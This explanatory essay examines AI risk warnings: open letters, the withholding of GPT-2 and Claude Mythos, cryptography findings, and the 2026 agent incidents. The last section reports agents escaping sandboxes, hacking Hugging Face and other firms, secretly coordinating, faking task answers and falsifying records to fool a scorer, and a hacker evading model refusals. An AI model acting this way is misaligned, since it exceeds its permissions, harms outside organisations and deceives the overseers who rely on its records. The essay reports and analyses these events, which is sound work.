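Other critics thought that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The pause letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who objected within days that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. This was only partly fair, since the letter mentions propaganda and jobs and calls for companies to be liable for harm their AI causes. The objection fits the May 2023 statement better, because extinction is the only AI risk it mentions. Survey experiments have since found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, though they can't measure how newspapers and parliaments divide their attention.

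People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction can still agree that AI systems should be tested before release. In September 2026 an AI critic interviewed by *WIRED* dismissed talk of doom as a distraction. In a passage quoted by Moskovitz (2026), the critic says that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it decided to collapse, and that builders need permits. Barto, who signed the pause letter, had made nearly the same comparison in 2023, saying that engineers with a new way to build a bridge don't just let the public try it.

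AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, has argued that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Talk of future disasters may distract regulators from what the product does now, and strict rules may keep out smaller competitors that cannot afford to follow them. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic suggested a slowdown only days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

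The timing fits the accusation but doesn't prove it. A danger can be real even if a company profits from talking about it. Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement, and many other signatories don't sell AI. Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, where companies list risks mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

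People who make this accusation can have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have spread the idea that warnings about AI are a campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston is not neutral either, since he signed the MisAnthropic statement and runs a group that campaigns on AI. That statement makes a version of the marketing charge, but many of its signatories believe the danger is real and object to a company warning about it and then selling shares.

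A better test of whether a company's warning is sincere is what the company gives up. Anthropic's June proposal would not require it to give up anything until every competitor agreed, so by this test the proposal is little evidence either way.

Some experts thought the fear was unfounded. When the extinction statement came out, Ng wrote that AI would help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so people should develop it faster. Those benefits are a reason not to delay, but AI could reduce those risks and still create a new one. In July 2023 the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a letter in which more than 1,300 people called AI a force for good rather than a threat to humanity. Like the extinction statement, the letter showed what a group of people believed but didn't include enough of an argument for readers to judge whether the group was right.

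### Whether the letters worked

Some people who signed the pause letter considered it a success even though no lab paused. Perilli called it the only way to get the attention it got from the media and regulators. Reiner thought companies had slowed down but said nobody could know. Perilli's claim is about attention, while Reiner's is about behavior. People may pay more attention to a problem without any decision-maker taking up a new proposal, and a government can discuss a proposal for years without anyone behaving differently.

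The strongest case for the March 2023 letter's influence is that it drew public attention. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and it set off weeks of public argument. Interest in AI risk would have grown anyway, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and GPT-4 came out that same month. But few people outside the field had discussed a pause before, and the letter is probably why a proposal for a six-month pause made front pages that week.

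The letters' effect on decision-makers' agendas is less clear. OpenAI had raised the idea of slowing down before the pause letter came out, and the letter quotes an OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021. By 2026 OpenAI was proposing an international body that could slow development, and Anthropic had proposed its conditional suspension, but AI was also far more capable by then. The letters may have made it easier for people in power to talk about slowing down, but nobody can say how much sooner they did so as a result.

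There is almost no evidence that the letters changed what developers did. The pause letter's signatories had asked labs to stop training, but Google was training Gemini throughout the following six months. No developer released a model that clearly surpassed GPT-4 in that period, which might look like the slowdown Reiner suspected. Showing that the letter caused a delay would require something like an internal schedule from March 2023 and a dated decision to delay because of the letter, and no company has published such evidence.

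The one-sentence extinction statement could hardly fail by this measure, because it required no action. The October 2025 statement called for a ban, but none followed in its first year. The MisAnthropic statement did not stop the share sale. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November, but nobody has shown that the statement contributed to the fall. By early December fewer than three weeks had passed, too little time to tell whether the statement had affected hiring or laws.

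### Why signatures are poor evidence of expert opinion

The number of experts who sign an open letter doesn't show what share of experts agree with it. If 300 sign, the organisers may have asked 400 or 5,000, so the share who signed could be 75% or 6%, but the published list would be the same. A survey also records the people who say no, while a list of signatures leaves out everyone who disagrees, doesn't care or never heard of the letter.

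Comparing the number of signatures on open letters can give a misleading picture of expert opinion. The extinction statement had just over 300 signatures at its release, while the BCS letter, which rejected the danger, had more than 1,300. The difference could reflect how many people the organizers of each letter contacted.

A count of signatures also mixes experts with everyone else. People can sign the MisAnthropic statement by filling in a web form and confirming their email address, neither of which shows what they know about AI. The names on its page include winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. They may have good reasons for objecting to Anthropic's conduct, but their signatures don't show how AI researchers judge the technical risk. The names can also be wrong. In the pause letter's first days, the list included Xi Jinping,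 and Yann LeCun had to say that he had not signed.

A signature also does not show what the signatory believes. Vardi and Koppel both signed the pause letter, although Vardi rejected most of it and Koppel wanted to go further. A survey could have recorded their views on the danger, the pause and regulation separately.

An open letter is better evidence for a narrower claim, that some serious AI researchers worry about extinction. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures were enough to show this in 2023, and three hundred more added little further evidence.

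Whether people sign also depends on how risky signing is for them. In November 2025 the institute found that only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the call to ban superintelligence. Eight months later more than 1,200 employees of AI developers signed the statement asking for help with slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The July statement was milder, asking the US government to help build tools rather than calling for a ban. That month's disclosures about AI models hacking other organisations may also have changed some minds. But employees also take much less risk when they sign something their boss has already signed, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the July statement.

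## Decisions to withhold a model or a discovery

Withholding a finished model is a much greater sacrifice for an AI developer than signing a letter, because the developer loses sales and sometimes the credit for getting there first. Scientists have withheld dangerous results before, most famously in nuclear physics, but AI researchers usually published their models along with their papers. OpenAI departed from that practice in February 2019, when it withheld a language model called GPT-2. Anthropic restricted access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and by December both companies were withholding some findings about cryptography. Each time, the developer had identified the risk itself and knew more about it than anyone who might want to check its assessment.

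### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that few would at first, which would give people time to discuss what to do.

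OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, as increasingly large versions. The February version had 124 million parameters, the values that training adjusts. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, after a delay of almost nine months (Synced, 2019).

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to create hype. Zachary Lipton, an AI researcher quoted in TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), wrote that the company had applied "now-standard tools" to a big new dataset. The Next Web traced the alarming headlines to an ordinary press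 arrangement in which OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, so stories about an AI too dangerous to release all appeared on the same day.

GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, as critics said, but an old method can still produce a harmful tool once someone spends enough on it. A better criticism is that OpenAI had little evidence for its warnings. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, later accepted this. He wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that the team had warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it, although it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones.

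OpenAI used the delay to gather some of the missing evidence and gave four research organisations access to the full model. In August, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of GPT-2's better articles for the test, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their causes.

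OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. But if 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were synthetic, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the posts people wrote, it would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The delay therefore added to what was known about the problem but did not produce a reliable defence.

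When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it had no way to monitor what people did with downloaded copies. It also justified the release by noting that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. This is a fair argument for the last step, but a developer could use it to justify releasing almost anything by making each step small enough.

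Howard estimated that rebuilding GPT-2 would cost up to about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt it, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model five times as large. Some developers of similar models, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, also withheld their larger versions, so OpenAI's example had some influence.

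Two master's students at Brown University who had no experience with language models rebuilt the full GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it before OpenAI did. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect synthetic text. OpenAI had also withheld its training data, so the students made their own version. People were still downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

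Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. Nobody can test this, but his argument about cost is stronger. He estimates that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $250 by 2024, and a company cannot control a technology for long when its price falls that fast.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Clark and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, went on to co-found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it had a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offered the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical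 software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model.

This warning came with far more evidence than the one about GPT-2. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. It described a few that developers had fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but any change to the text would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April.

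The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In one, a model has to take over a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

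In May, about six weeks after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many people in cybersecurity thought the public reaction had gone too far. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that a rival OpenAI model appeared to be just as good as Mythos in outside tests. Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who had made a video about the danger within days of the announcement, put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

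The research group Epoch AI gave the most careful answer in June, separating two skills that the debate had treated as one. It combined about fifteen sets of tests of exploiting known flaws and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, and partly because both scored near the maximum on the older tests.

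Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but could not determine how large an advance it was at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded far more serious flaws than in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found only one minor flaw. The review gives stronger support to the claim that Mythos was dangerous than to the impression that only Mythos could have found all those flaws.

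Keeping the model from attackers for a few more months helped only as far as people could repair software in that time, and they did fix flaws, but slowly. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down.

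In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 2 June it gave about 150 more organisations access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June, 18 days after the update, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. If a user asks for help in a high-risk area such as hacking or biology, Fable 5's safeguards block the answer and usually pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders, with some of those safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

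Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. This fits the plan it announced in April, and the work may have been nearly finished in May. But Anthropic was both selling the model and judging whether its safeguards were good enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that on 12 June Anthropic cut off all customers from both new models after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. It later restored access.

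Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restrictions like these achieve little. He says that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and that safeguards cannot distinguish a criminal from a security professional who types the same request. He describes a relatively unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two older commercial models. The hacker presented his requests as authorised work, and the models objected ten times in more than 1,000 sessions.

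Uren's argument is stronger against trying to keep such abilities from criminals permanently than against giving defenders a head start. Uren wants governments to concentrate on strengthening defences, which is what the Glasswing partners were using the model to do. Anthropic has since tried to tell users apart by checking who they are. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. The public waited nine weeks for a version with safeguards, and the less restricted version was still limited to approved users six months after the first announcement.

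### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a fast solution to one of these problems, every system that depends on it is in danger. Fixing a flaw in one program may take two weeks, but replacing an encryption method around the world takes years.

Anthropic has published some of its cryptography findings and withheld others. On 30 November 2026, it released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. According to The Record's December article *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems.

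Outsiders could check these results because a computer can verify the proofs. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

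The public knows much less about the other findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed to *The Record* that there were separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged organisations to replace older methods faster, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they found. The *New York Times* then reported, in a story summarised by Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

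The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The delay is meant to give organisations time to switch methods, but it is too early to say how long it will last or whether organisations will use it well. Few people outside the companies and the officials they informed can judge how serious the weaknesses are. The published papers make it easier to believe that AI can find such weaknesses, but they do not show how serious the unpublished ones are. The NSA is also not a neutral adviser, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and a secret weakness can be useful to it.

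Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, opposed slowing the research. She argued for careful disclosure in a December essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, but wrote that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If a hostile government finds a weakness while American researchers have stopped looking, it can read the traffic of people who believe they are safe.

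The case for a pause is that every new finding is another secret someone could steal, and that finding weaknesses faster doesn't help organisations replace their encryption faster. Which side is right depends mainly on how soon others would make the same discoveries. The GPT-2 case supports Goldwasser's side, since at least five groups rebuilt the model within about six months, but they knew it was possible and had a published description to work from. Howard observed in 2019 that the hard part of technology is often showing that something can be done. By that reasoning, even announcing that a weakness exists gives rivals some help, but officials can hardly tell millions of organisations to hurry without giving a reason.

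### Why a mild outcome does not settle the matter

When a developer holds something back and no disaster follows, the danger may never have existed, or the caution may have worked.

Suppose developers build 1,000 models and 200 are dangerous, but nobody can tell which ones. A dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a visible disaster within a year if the developers release it, and a 5% chance if they hold it back. The other 800 models never cause one.

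- If the developers release all 1,000 models, 100 cause disasters and 900 do not. Of those 900, 100 are dangerous. A quiet year therefore lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous from 20% to about 11%.
- If the developers withhold all 1,000, 10 cause disasters and 990 do not. Of those 990, 190 are dangerous. A quiet year lowers the chance only to about 19%.

If a year passes without incident after a model's release, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model is safe. When the developer has withheld the model, the lack of incidents is almost no evidence, because people would expect it whether or not the model was safe.

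GPT-2 is easier to judge than the other two cases because OpenAI eventually released all of it. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse the team had listed happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects had so far been milder than the team expected. OpenAI could probably have published the full model in February 2019 without much harm, but it did not know that then, and withholding the largest version for nine months did little harm.

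The calm after Fable 5's public release is harder to interpret because the model had safeguards and defenders had already spent two months fixing software. Its record can help show whether those safeguards work, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

Given what people could have known at the time, a delay is justified if the expected harm it prevents outweighs what is lost by waiting. That expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by its size and by the share of it that the delay would prevent. Critics of GPT-2's staged release mostly argued about the chance and size of the harm, but the case for delay was at least as weak on the share it would prevent, since the people best able to run a large disinformation campaign could also afford to build their own model. The case for Project Glasswing was stronger on this point because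 its partners could repair specific flaws before attackers found them. For the withheld cryptography findings, the share of harm prevented depends on how many organisations replace their old methods before someone else discovers the same weaknesses.

### What repeated alarms cost

Even a reasonable warning can reduce trust. If a developer warns only when the chance of serious harm is 10%, and always judges that chance correctly, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that no serious harm follows any of its first five warnings. An audience that then stopped listening would be ignoring an accurate source. But a company that exaggerates for publicity would have the same record, and most people have no other way to tell the two apart. Meyer found that officials listen most to warners with a good track record, which suggests that this loss of trust could matter a great deal.

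Clark drew a similar lesson from GPT-2. He thinks people who understand a technology can often foresee how others will misuse it, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He also thinks that a warning without enough evidence provokes a backlash. Anthropic's 2026 warning met his standard of evidence much better than OpenAI's had in 2019. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" and that others would have similar abilities before long, but, like OpenAI in 2019, it gave no probability.

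Developers could lose less trust if they stated how likely they thought the harm was, when it might happen, and whether the current model or its successors worried them. A company that gives a one-in-ten chance can be right even if nothing happens, and after enough such forecasts outsiders can check whether about a tenth came true. Stating low odds would also make headlines less dramatic, but that would be a disadvantage only for a company that wants publicity.

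## The 2026 agent incidents and insider warnings

Until July 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI had to rely mainly on arguments, forecasts and laboratory studies. Then, in just over two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, a senior colleague publicly agreed, and the company's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

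### What the models did

OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) said the models had found a previously unknown flaw in software inside the sandbox, got online and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

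Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to fake the answers, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that program.

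According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. A few agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join, but at the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents using the message board took part.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding between them, so the models did not have to break out of their test environment. By the time of the disclosure,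 Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The three Anthropic models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published the package. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warned that three cases were too few to show that newer models behave better.

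On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed a mistake by Irregular, the same testing company (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A day earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that models took unauthorised actions in its own tests after it deliberately gave them internet access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

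News reports gave different numbers of victims because they counted different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's 28 July update says the models entered four accounts on four services, using login details already exposed on the internet. In two of the accounts they only read what was there, and OpenAI found no sign that they had broken into the services themselves. So the models broke into Hugging Face's own systems and accessed customers' accounts at up to four other companies.

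Those figures covered only the Hugging Face attack. In July OpenAI described only "a small number" of other cases, but according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), it had acknowledged dozens by late September. A company's first count is therefore best treated as a minimum while it is still investigating. Some of the additional incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

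### The alarms before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the staff who responded traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents used a shared software service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

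On 4 July the agents overloaded that service and it went down. The security team took it offline the next day and blocked the weaknesses it knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were online again on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI's investigators did not find that the company's own models were responsible until after another alarm on 19 July.

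The response to the June alarm failed because the staff on call, who received it and worked out the cause, did not think it serious enough to stop a test. Managers who might have taken it more seriously did not know about the message board. OpenAI has not said how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the decision not to stop the test would be easier to understand.

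OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system may be worse at catching agents that misbehave in new ways.

### The insiders

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. ABC News called Coxon a safety researcher, but Coxon described working on pre-training for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pre-training is the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

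The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* sets out the argument behind the posts. Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, but did not accuse either of faking it. In this account, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop. Coxon did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

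Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so had nothing to gain from making the company's technology sound powerful. This answers the charge of "doom marketing" better than any company statement could. It is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though it does not show that Coxon was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. NDTV also quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

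Hubinger's warning was more precise than most, because Hubinger said how likely the harm was, over what period, and which systems would cause it. But Hubinger did not explain how the figure was calculated, so nobody can check the reasoning. Coxon's warning covers the period to about 2030 and Hubinger's covers the period to 2036, so a person could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

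On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Its most specific claim, as reported by ABC News, was that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The claim is about what agents might be able to do if companies do not act, so the absence of a takeover by September 2027, when that period ends, would not prove it wrong.

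Amodei also outlined a plan for companies and governments to keep AI under the control of responsible people. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had distinguished two meanings of slowing down: a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and an industry slowing down together under rules that outsiders can verify. Anthropic said it was already doing the first and wanted the second "as soon as possible". Like Anthropic's June proposal, the second would bind its competitors too.

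Sam Altman also acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk pointed to a 2014 post in which he had said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says that Robinson called the company's culture "broken" and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the companies that train the most capable models.

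If employees followed Bengio's advice, those companies would lose skilled people and some credibility, and different people would be responding to the next incident. Whether leaving does more good than staying depends on how much a worried employee can change from inside. Coxon thought competition made such change difficult, while Hubinger stayed but still criticised the company publicly.

### What the sceptics said

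People had disabled some of the models' guardrails in all the incidents that the companies disclosed in July and August, and some observers played down the incidents for this reason. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic said its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary customer's chatbot will start hacking.

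The 2026 agent incidents are much better evidence about what can happen inside AI companies. The developers did not ask the models to leave the sandbox. They will create the same conditions again, because they have to run some tests without guardrails to find out what a model can do.

The objection also doesn't apply to incidents that happened outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet task during training could not open the files it needed and tried to break through the restrictions to get online. In September, another OpenAI agent escaped while searching for information.

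A second question is how much the models were to blame and how much careless testing was. On 30 July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the models' behaviour was the smaller problem. By 31 August, when it was also discussing the British institute's tests, it listed two faults in the models alongside its security failures. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

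To study where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI system playing the outside world. The model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic sells, did not misbehave as much. This suggests that rewarding cheating can produce a model that attacks outsiders to finish a task. It does not show that rewarding cheating caused the actual incidents, and Anthropic says it was probably only part of the cause.

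Other critics accepted that the incidents happened but rejected the talk of extinction. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and security at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets far more media hype than its likelihood deserves. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said people should take worried insiders seriously, but thought that going from models exceeding their instructions to an existential threat required several large logical leaps. He was more concerned about hacking and biological or chemical weapons (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

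In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. The runaway self-improvement did not happen on that schedule. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's post was another that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Meyer's research on war warnings supports that complaint, since officials find warnings more useful when they come with options.

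The leaps Narayan identifies are real. OpenAI shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing, and the companies' accounts describe no agent that could have prevented a shutdown. Loss of control on the scale Coxon fears would require agents that can hide from their developers or survive a shutdown. The incidents offer some evidence about whether agents can hide what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they examined. The changes were small, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. But people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done.

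One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The claim that it might be the last is harder to support than the claim that it was major, because OpenAI reported another escape within a month.

### What the companies stopped and what they added

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work after the July incidents. Most of it involved reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

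| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, from late July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | From 23 July, with tests running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning exercises for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still stopped on 31 August |
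| OpenAI | Training and running its most capable models | Still stopped on 26 September |

These pauses were shorter than the six months the 2023 letter had asked for, and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and the company announced it on 18 August, after it had ended. Anthropic announced its own on 31 August, so outsiders could not hold either company to its pause while it was under way. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report.

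Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable rather than ad hoc, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

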